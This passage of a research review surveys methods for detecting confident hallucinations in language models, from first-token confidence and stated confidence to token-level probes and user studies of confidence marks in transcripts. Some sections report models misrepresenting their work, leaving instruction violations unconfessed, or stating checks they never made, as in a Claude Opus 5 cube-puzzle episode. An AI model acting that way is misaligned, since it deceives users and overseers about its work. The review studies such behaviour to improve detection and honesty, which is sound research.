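|---|---|---|
| The model has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Using ten neutral prompts, three base models wrongly answered 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and 7% to 11% of such questions in Natural Questions. Prompts that demanded accuracy did not prevent these errors. For example, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean after being told to keep strictly to facts. On average, 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure, so high-certainty errors do not depend on unusual prompts.

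The researchers also tested whether the models really had the answers they had counted as known. They used steering, which changes a model's internal state while it answers:

$$E'=E+\alpha(F-H)$$

Here $E$ is the current state, $F$ and $H$ are the average states for right and wrong answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help mainly where the right answer is already in the model. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This gives some support to the distinction between known and unknown questions, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

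The 9% to 43% range covers only errors on questions whose answers the model knows, so it is not the share of all errors that a confidence flag would miss. Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, consistently answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and never answered 31% correctly. If neutral prompts make it answer 5.2% of the known questions incorrectly, that adds about 3.4 errors per 100 questions to the 31 it gets wrong anyway. Only about one error in ten is then on a known question, and on Natural Questions it is about one in twenty. Both studies focus on errors the model makes despite knowing the answer and set aside those caused by missing or false knowledge, such as a common misconception learned from training data.

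The follow-up then compared methods for detecting errors. Methods based on low certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty errors. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those errors for their high certainty. The probe results are more informative, since probes played no part in the selection. A simple probe on one middle layer did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on others, and training it on more high-certainty errors improved it further. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst.

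These experiments used open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and answers of at most ten tokens. Gemma 2 made errors with about the same certainty, or slightly more, at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion, so size alone did not help within that range. Frontier models are trained differently, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model have very different levels of certainty. In both studies, about 20% of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher. A developer who kept the base model's threshold after instruction tuning would therefore miss many more errors.

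This does not prove that the tuned model's scores are worse at ranking answers. Correct answers may have moved up the scale as well, in which case a new threshold would solve much of the problem. *HACK* allows a fairer comparison because it fitted a separate threshold for each model:

| Measure of certainty | Questions | Certain errors, base Mistral | Certain errors, tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
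| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Instruction tuning made the problem worse on both sets of questions when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, but slightly worse on one set and better on the other when it was measured by first-token probability. Tuning probably concentrates the model's output on one answer, so ten samples agree more often whether that answer is right or wrong. Developers who rely on repeated sampling may therefore lose more from instruction tuning than those who read token probabilities and reset the threshold.

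### What the first token catches

Uncertainty still catches many errors, and it can do so cheaply. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, define a score from the model's first meaningful answer token. They take the 100 most probable candidates for that token, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

$$\phi=1-\frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It should not be read as a chance of being correct. An even split between two candidates gives $1-\ln 2/\ln 100\approx0.85$, although the model is undecided between them.

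Gabriel and Wang tested the score on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two collections. They compared it with agreement among ten extra samples and with a confidence rating from 0 to 100 that the model itself generated.

| Score | Answers generated | AUC, PopQA | AUC, TriviaQA | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
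| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence did at least as well as sampling with about an eleventh of the computation for generation. It significantly outperformed agreement in meaning in only three of the six combinations of model and collection, so it is fairer to call it as good than better. Combining the two measures raised the AUC by an average of only 0.021, which suggests that they mostly detect the same uncertainty. First-token confidence worked better on PopQA, where the models answered only 24% of questions correctly, perhaps because many of their errors were guesses.

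This result is compatible with those of Simhi and colleagues. At an AUC of 0.82, a wrong answer still outranks a right one in about 18% of random pairs, which allows for many confident errors. Gabriel and Wang say they do not expect their score to identify high-confidence falsehoods. They recommend it as a first check before a search or a human review. The score also applies only to short answers, where one token often determines the rest.

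### Asking a model how sure it is

Many commercial services hide token probabilities, but users can still ask a model how confident it is. They can request a confidence number along with the answer, or show the model a finished answer and ask for the probability that it is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the stated number cannot automatically replace token probabilities, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

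Earlier studies disagreed about which measure of a model's confidence is better. A 2023 study found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, one study favoured agreement among samples, and another favoured token probability for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the method of measurement can determine the result.

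Researchers asked five open models questions from four collections, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then measured each answer's token probabilities with different text before it, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. One condition used only the question, and another used the prompt that had produced the answer.

| Score for the same answers | AUC | Expected calibration error |
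|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence appeared to rank answers better than the token score with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The calibration errors are nearly equal only because the token score is usually too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt clearly changed which of the two measures ranked answers better. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, not the position of the answer.

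The original prompt is the natural choice for a system that flags its own fabrications, because the model already computes the probabilities under that prompt as it writes. With that prompt, token probability did better on both measures.

Kim and Kang also inserted prewritten answers into the model's reply and let it add only a probability. Its stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and tended to be higher for the model's own errors. This suggests that stated confidence may partly reflect how difficult the question seems rather than whether the answer is correct.

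Language models' stated confidence is often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on some tasks models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token-probability confidence. The worst failures came when accuracy was low and the first-token probabilities were spread out, so models stated high confidence even when their token probabilities indicated uncertainty. The software could not read a confidence value from some replies.

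According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when given a minimal prompt, so a threshold on stated confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on a set of multiple-choice questions in English and African languages. The two scores were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and the African languages.

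### Training models to report doubt

A model's internal states may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that calibration and stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in these states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that reads an internal estimate of accuracy and steers the stated confidence to match it. This substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested.

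Another approach is to change the model through further training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one test, the researchers read the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, and computed

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

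If the model assigns probability 0.6 to the digit 9 and 0.4 to the digit 5, the score is 0.79. Using only the more probable digit would hide the model's uncertainty.

With this score, training raised the AUC from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those used in training. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, from 0.312 to 0.228. The trained model was therefore only slightly better on these questions than always stating a confidence of 0.5, which would score 0.25.

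*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how consistently it answered. Its title describes a pre-registered negative result followed by a "post-hoc rescue", so the successful version needs a fresh test.

Researchers have also trained models to report errors after they answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that writes a separate report on whether its answer followed its instructions. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer. This separation matters because ordinary rewards can favour a confident guess, for the reasons given in the discussion of grading.

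In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI measured an average false negative rate of 4.4%, meaning that the model broke its instructions and did not report it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of those violations unreported. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on the same experiment, says that when the model misbehaved, it reported the fact at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations.

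Almost all the misses occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confident fabrications probably belong to the second group. Training of this kind can reveal a shortcut the model took, because its output contains the evidence, but an invented date may leave no such evidence.

There is some evidence that training models to admit factual errors also makes them more likely to admit other kinds of dishonesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more likely to admit hidden goals in adversarial tests. This result does not show that the models became better at detecting factual errors.

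### Abstention and self-report in frontier models

Developers publish some relevant measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics. The model cannot search the web, and each reply counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

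Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor's, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. In September, Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, for a slightly lower net score. However, Anthropic found markedly less hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

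A good net score can hide weak self-flagging. For example, one model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstain on 10, while another answers 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 50. Both have a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 30. But on the questions each model doesn't get right, the first gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining 75% of the time, and the second 17% of the time.

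The most accurate language model can still rank well below others at admitting what it doesn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy and on the overall index in AA-Omniscience, based on independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It ranked only 15th on how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it could admit ignorance.

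Abstention results show how many wrong answers a model gave instead of declining, but not what probability it assigned to them. A developer with access to token probabilities might be able to flag some of those answers.

Models have improved more clearly at reporting problems with their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which models needed a search tool that was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for such errors. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the results compare the models but do not estimate error rates in ordinary use. A missing tool is easier to report than an invented fact because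 the failed search appears in the conversation.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 shows that a model can also express doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. The company used other Claude models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest worrying pattern was that the model gave confident final answers that its reasoning did not support. In one episode, the model was solving a puzzle about a folded cube and chose option B in its reasoning because B was a typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals aligned, as if it had checked. Most of these cases involved mathematics. In internal use, Anthropic found comparably misleading accounts of a calculation in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies.

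Anthropic also examined the model's internal states with a tool that translates them into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions labelled content as a fabrication while the model was writing it. This suggests that a probe could detect some fabrications that the finished text states confidently. But the transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and monitoring systems had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often this signal appears when the model invents a fact.

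## Detectors that mark fabricated spans during generation

In a single sentence of a biography, a language model might name a scientist's employer correctly but invent the year she joined. One score for the whole answer would apply to both details, so a useful detector has to flag the year alone. Older checking tools split a finished answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each, but one sentence can yield tens of claims, and each can need several searches.

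*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scores every token as the model writes it. The probe targets entities, defined as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, and a detector can judge it before the sentence ends.

### Training data with many invented details

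To train such a probe, the researchers needed long answers containing many fabrications, each of them labeled. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. These included questions on 1,000 narrow topics such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for referenced answers, and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. Less famous cases mostly produced refusals, which are no use for training. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, so the answers probably contain more invented details than ordinary answers do.

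Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and searched for evidence on them. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as fabricated. They discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word, because the labeller occasionally returned text that wasn't in the answer. Half of the spans in one model's answers were at most five tokens long.

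Some errors extend beyond a single entity. For example, a scientist and the National Academy of Sciences may both be real, but the academy may never have elected her. In such cases, the labeller often marked a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

### The probe and the span loss

At each token $i$, the probe takes the model's hidden state $\mathbf h_i$, the long list of numbers that one of its layers has computed at that point. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

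$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf w^\top \mathbf h_i+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The hidden state comes from a layer 95% of the way through the model. The model computes that state anyway, so the detector adds very little computation.

Training usually penalizes wrong scores with cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for a fabricated item and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a sound one. Applying this penalty to every token can penalize accurate scores, because a labelled span is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. If the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, its output is close to ideal, but the penalty is 8.4, nearly all of it for failing to flag "born", "in" and "20".

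Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second term that looks only at the highest score in each span:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{CE}\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for fabricated and 0 for sound, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy penalty, and $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. For "born in 2002", the second term is $-\ln 0.90\approx 0.11$. If the date were right, the same scores would make that term $-\ln 0.10\approx 2.3$, so every token in a sound span has to score low to keep the penalty small. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and then to concentrate on the one that reveals the error.

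A second version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's earlier layers. The adapters give the probe better hidden states to work from, but they also change the model's output.

### Results on long answers

The researchers tested the probes on new answers and scored each entity by its highest-scoring token. They compared the probes with three uncertainty scores. For one of these, semantic entropy, they cut the answer off just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. A page with 40 entities therefore needs 400 extra continuations. The recall figures below are for a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities. HealthBench is a set of medical questions that the probes were not trained on.

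| Score, Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUC | HealthBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the entity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Highest token entropy in the entity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes' advantage over uncertainty scores is much smaller on short trivia answers. Token entropy had an AUC of 0.84 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, where it slightly beat the linear probe. Uncertainty scores seem to work much worse on long answers. One likely reason is that a paragraph can continue in many acceptable ways, so a low probability at the start of a name often means only that the model could have mentioned someone else.

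Suppose a page contains 40 named entities and 8 of them are invented. The best probe would mark about six of the invented entities and miss two, and it would also mark about three genuine ones. Semantic entropy would mark about three invented entities and three genuine ones. If only 2 of the 40 were invented, the best probe would mark one or two of them, along with about four genuine entities. The reader might also see marks on words outside any entity, which the test does not count.

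The probe with adapters can make the model's answers worse, which the AUC does not measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model, with the training settings used for the main results, a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty for changing the model's output avoided this damage, raising the figure to 53% while lowering the AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

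Because the scores are available during generation, a system can also stop mid-answer and output "I don't know." Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA's short factual questions, halting whenever a token scored above 0.5. For every 100 questions, the larger Llama's wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but its right answers fell from 21 to 10. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

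### What the labels can support

These scores all depend on the labeller. A person who independently checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84% of them, but with so small a sample the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeller found 729 of them (80.6%), but marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as fabricated. Real answers may be harder to check than passages based on Wikipedia.

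The detector missed 175 planted errors, all in text it had not identified as entities. It correctly labelled every planted error that it did identify as an entity. The main test would count fabrications outside the identified entities as neither hits nor misses, so the detector's recall over all the fabricated text on a page is unknown.

The false alarms matter more for the AUC. On the page with 8 invented entities and 32 genuine ones, the labeller would, at the measured rates, mark about 6.4 of the invented entities and 5.1 of the genuine ones as fabricated, so 44% of its "fabricated" labels would be wrong. Judged against those labels, a detector that was always right would have an AUC of only $0.56+0.44/2=0.78$, because it would get right the 56% of comparisons that involve a real fabrication and do no better than chance on the rest.

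The probe with adapters scored 0.90, which is higher than this perfect detector. Fabrications may have been much more common than one in five (the ceiling reaches 0.90 when 44% of the entities are invented), or the labeller may make fewer mistakes on real answers. The probe may also have learned some of the labeller's mistakes. The labeller marks a true but obscure detail as fabricated if a web search fails to confirm it, so a probe trained on thousands of such labels could learn to flag whatever is obscure. Label noise could therefore make the reported scores too low or too high. Relabelling 224 answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 barely changed the AUC, but that model is related to the original labeller and may well make the same mistakes.

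### Whether the model recognises its own inventions

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe detects fabrications better when it runs on the model that wrote the text. They passed each of five models' answers through the others, and AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when the probe ran on a different model. The gap should be larger if probes mainly detect an internal signal that the writing model is inventing something. Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did better on text from smaller models, which is consistent with probes relying partly on what the model they run on knows about the facts.

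Asking the model directly worked much worse. When the researchers showed a model sentences from its own long answer and asked whether each contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68. Training the model to answer that question helped only slightly.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared the hidden states of the model that wrote a text with those of another model reading it. The task was harder, finding the exact token where a fabrication begins. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, read text by the larger Mistral 7B. The best classifier on SmolLM2's states had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, against 0.221 for the best one on Mistral's states and 0.005 for chance. Simpler classifiers did slightly better on Mistral's states, and the test contained only 57 tokens where a fabrication began, too few to show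 which model's states work better, though a large advantage for the model that wrote the text looks unlikely. Both did poorly. Even on SmolLM2's own text, where fabrications were more common, only about half the tokens flagged by the most precise classifier were correct, and it found less than a quarter of the starting points.

A detector can also work without the hidden states of the model that generated the text. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, computed 33 measurements for each word in answers and summaries that were supposed to follow a source document. They cover whether the word appears in the source, whether the source supports the sentence, and how improbable the word is under a small outside model. A network that processes the measurements in sequence reached an AUC of 0.84, which fell by less than 4% on text from models it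 had not been trained on.

Itkin's network benefits from the tendency of fabricated words to occur in succession. The next word was also fabricated 90% of the time after a fabricated word, compared with 0.6% after one that wasn't fabricated. Itkin also cites Snel and Oh's finding that token entropy detects the first token of a fabricated span with an AUC near 0.8 but is close to chance on the rest. The invented "Dr Hathaway" fits this pattern, since the surname looked doubtful only at "Hath". A detector that reads in sequence can use evidence from the first token to judge the ones that follow.

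Itkin's result is limited as evidence about invented facts. In one run, measurements of the text alone, chiefly its overlap with the source, gave an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.845 for all 33 measurements. A model answering from memory has no source, so that overlap can't be measured. The F1 was also just 0.24, because only 5.6% of the words were fabricated.

Simhi and colleagues, however, compared pairs of models on questions both could answer and found that their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. A probe trained on a general set of errors was also worse at detecting a model's errors than one trained on that model's own errors. These errors were about facts the model knew, whereas Obeso and colleagues asked for a lot of detail, much of which probably no model of that size knows, and obscure details look doubtful to any reader. A probe on the generating model's own states may therefore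 matter most for errors about familiar facts.

### Later detectors and unfamiliar tasks

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025), Liang and Wang replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They trained it on the labelled answers released by Obeso and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, it had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. On HealthBench, the linear probe had a slightly higher AUC.

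The paper's results table gives reasons for caution. For every probe, the accuracy and AUC figures are identical to four decimal places. Token entropy has an AUC of 0.31 on trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B, although Obeso and colleagues measured 0.94 for the same model's answers to questions from the same collection. Guessing would give 0.5, and an AUC that far below it usually means the score's direction has been reversed. On one set of long answers, the neural probe caught only 8% of the fabrications at its working threshold.

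In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Min, Pang and colleagues trained separate language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to read a finished text and score each token. The training data were mathematical solutions by GPT-4o mini in which four other models had marked the errors. GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test data. A wrong step in a proof differs from an invented name, but in both cases the aim is to mark the exact words.

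The detectors reached an F1 of 60% to 69% on four sets of mathematics problems, and even the smallest beat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size. These F1 scores come only from solutions that contain an error, where false alarms are less of a problem. On correct solutions to one problem set, the largest detector left 98.7% of tokens unmarked, which amounts to about 13 false marks per 1,000 tokens.

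Performance fell sharply on unfamiliar material:

| Text to check | F1, trained on mathematics | F1, trained on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by GPT-4o mini | 65% | 65% |
| Code by GPT-4o mini, two test sets | 49% and 41% | 74% and 70% |
| Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 42% |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash, two test sets | 22% and 28% | 68% and 57% |

Adding code by both models and more mathematics by Gemini to the training data largely fixed the problem with code. It also caused more false alarms on code, where the share of tokens left unmarked in error-free programs fell from 95–99% to 90–95%. The extra mathematics barely helped with Gemini's solutions. A detector that reads the text instead of the hidden states of the model that wrote it may therefore still fail on some models' writing.

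Probes on hidden states have similar trouble. *PARALLAX* (2026) re-ran published methods and found that five were near chance on every collection of text. Only two independent methods were consistently better, and results transferred poorly between collections. On a legal collection, every method had an AUC of about 0.50. The probes of Obeso and colleagues stayed accurate on medical questions, but the same labeller had marked those answers and the training answers by the same rules. On long answers, their probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, however much trivia was added.

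### Fabrications with high certainty

Obeso and colleagues did not break down their results by how probable the model found its fabrications. At the same false positive rate, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the fabricated entities and the lowest-token-probability score caught 30%. The probe therefore caught some fabrications that the score missed, and these made up at least 42% of all the fabricated entities. The model was not necessarily nearly certain of them. Some may have contained a moderately improbable token, since genuine names often begin with one and the score's threshold has to be lenient enough to let those names through.

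Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested directly for confident errors, but in whole answers rather than spans. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions on company filings from the FinQA dataset. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Qwen3-8B's answers met this standard on 82% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong.

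Among the confident answers, the best signal from the models' own output, whether token probabilities or the model's judgement of whether its answer was true, had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the model. A linear probe on the hidden states, averaged over the answer, reached 0.70 to 0.77. The gap was widest for sign errors and for wrong calculations that used the right figures. Checking the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe ranked as most doubtful would catch 40% of its confident errors, compared with 23% if the answers were ranked by the model's own judgement.

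The probe's advantage is real, but its scores overstate how well it recognises false answers. In a smaller pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights had an AUC of about 0.63, purely from surface features of the text. A probe that read the trained models' states before they had written a word reached 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers, so much of what it detects is probably question difficulty. Detecting hard questions helps to decide which answers to review, but it can't show which number in an answer is wrong. The probes also failed to transfer between FinQA and another set of questions about financial reports. AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually left the probe worse than the output signals it was meant to improve on.

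*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary probes fail on errors a model repeats consistently. Wang's results don't support that strong a claim, at least for a probe trained on the task. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a more limited explanation, finding that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. A probe can therefore catch a name with no basis in stored knowledge, but it struggles when a real association leads the model to the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of J.K. Rowling being named as the publisher of her own book. Such errors are more common on popular topics.

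## Experiments with people correcting marked transcripts

An accurate flag changes the finished transcript only if a person notices it and acts on it. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested whether people do so, mostly by underlining or colouring the words that a speech recogniser scored as doubtful. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) went further than most by counting marked and unmarked errors separately.

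### Red underlining in dictated text

Sixteen people from a university campus each read newspaper paragraphs of about 20 words aloud to a speech recogniser, which got about 8.5% of the words wrong. They checked twenty results as plain text and twenty with marks. In the marked results, the red underline was stronger for words with lower confidence scores, and an underlined gap showed where the recogniser might have dropped a word. The scores came from a confusion network.

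The software hid the original paragraph before checking began. Participants then clicked each word they thought was wrong, and the software immediately fixed it using the correct text. This let the researchers measure how well people find errors without including the time spent typing corrections.

Participants found 84% of the errors with marks and 81% without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .388). They took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with marks and 9.0 without, so the marks didn't save time either. They clicked on slightly fewer correct words with marks, so they were not just clicking on every word marked in red.

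The overall figures hid two opposite effects. When a word's confidence was above 0.9, its underline was so pale that people could hardly see it. Vertanen and Kristensson therefore separated the errors above and below 0.9 and compared how often people found each group with and without underlining.

| Errors | Found without marks | Found with marks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% | .388 |
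| Confidence of 0.9 or lower (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% | .001 |
| Confidence above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% | .085 |

Marks helped people find more of the underlined errors, but people found fewer of the errors that were not underlined. This 11-point drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < .05. The researchers think it plausible that participants trusted the marks and stopped checking the rest of the text.

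### How many errors the marks must cover

These four percentages for underlined and other errors give a break-even point. Let $s$ be the share of errors that carry a visible mark. Marks add 11 percentage points to the detection of those errors and take 11 points from the detection of the others, so the overall change is

$$\Delta = 11s-11(1-s)=11(2s-1)$$

The gain is zero at $s=0.5$, so marks help overall only if they cover more than about half of the errors. In the experiment they covered about 62%, the share at which 92% and 71% average to 84%. At that share, the formula gives a gain of 2.6 points, close to the 3 points observed.

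Current confidence scores are near the break-even point. The nine systems that Kuhn and colleagues compared had recalls of 0.36 to 0.64, and the formula predicts results between a 3-point loss and a 3-point gain for that range. Dropped words make up about 18% of all errors. If they also count as unmarked, only the best system's recall stays above 0.5, at about 0.52.

The break-even estimate rests on one small study, and its least certain part is the loss on unmarked errors. If marks add $G$ points for marked errors and subtract $L$ points for unmarked ones, the gains and losses balance when the share of errors marked is $L/(G+L)$. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for $L$ of about −2 to 24 points. With $G$ held at 11, the break-even share could be anywhere from zero to 68%. It would probably also change with people's trust in the marks, which false alarms may reduce.

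Marks could also leave a corrected transcript with fewer errors overall but more fabrications. For example, marks might cover 60% of misrecognitions but only 20% of fabrications, because the recogniser assigned high confidence to most of the fabrications. By the same formula, the share of misrecognitions that people find would rise by 2 percentage points, while the share of fabrications they find would fall by nearly 7. This assumes that people overlook unmarked fabrications as readily as unmarked misrecognitions, which the experiment did not test.

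### Correcting while the audio plays

Kuhn and colleagues also ran an editing experiment with Whisper, a modern recogniser. Thirty-six native German speakers, all students or researchers, corrected its transcripts of three German recordings, each three minutes long. About 6% of the words were wrong. Participants edited while the audio played and could not replay it. The researchers chose this design to make the results depend less on each person's effort.

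Each participant corrected transcripts once with no marks, once with a balanced threshold and once with a high one. The balanced threshold underlined about 4% of the words in wavy red. The high threshold, a confidence of 0.99, underlined 13% to 21%, so more than half of its marks must have been false alarms. The researchers warned participants that a marked word could be right and an unmarked one wrong.

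The marks made no measurable difference to how much participants reduced the word error rate. Their corrections cut it by 47% without marks, 48% with marks at the balanced threshold and 45% with marks at the high threshold (p = .767).

The balanced marks did seem to affect which errors people edited. The odds of editing an error were 2.64 times as high if it was marked. For example, if people edited 40% of the unmarked errors, they would edit about 64% of the marked ones. With the high threshold the ratio was only 1.31, which is compatible with no effect. People may stop responding to marks when there are too many.

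The ratio of 2.64 is weaker evidence than the 2008 comparison. It appears to compare marked errors with unmarked ones in the same transcripts, and errors in low-confidence words may be easier to spot even without marks, for example because the words make no sense. Vertanen and Kristensson could rule this out for their own material, since people who saw no marks found the errors that would have been marked about as often as the others.

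The results of the two experiments are compatible. If half of the balanced marks were right, as in the English test of the same scores, they covered about a third of the errors. Based on the 2008 figures, we would then expect a loss of nearly 4 points. Kuhn and colleagues observed a gain of 1 point, but participants' results varied so widely (the standard deviation was about 15 points) that an experiment of this size could easily miss a loss of 4.

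Participants were lukewarm about the marks. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), they gave the balanced marks an average of 4.1 and the high-threshold marks 3.3. Eighteen preferred the balanced version and sixteen preferred no marks. However, the paper's preference counts add up to 40, and there were 36 participants. Of the sixteen who commented on the marks, ten called them irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while.

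Participants were not allowed to replay the audio, so they could check a marked word only against their memory and the surrounding text. This may be one reason they removed only about half of the errors. Kuhn and colleagues expect confidence marks to fail in unhurried editing as well, but they did not test this.

### Correcting with replay

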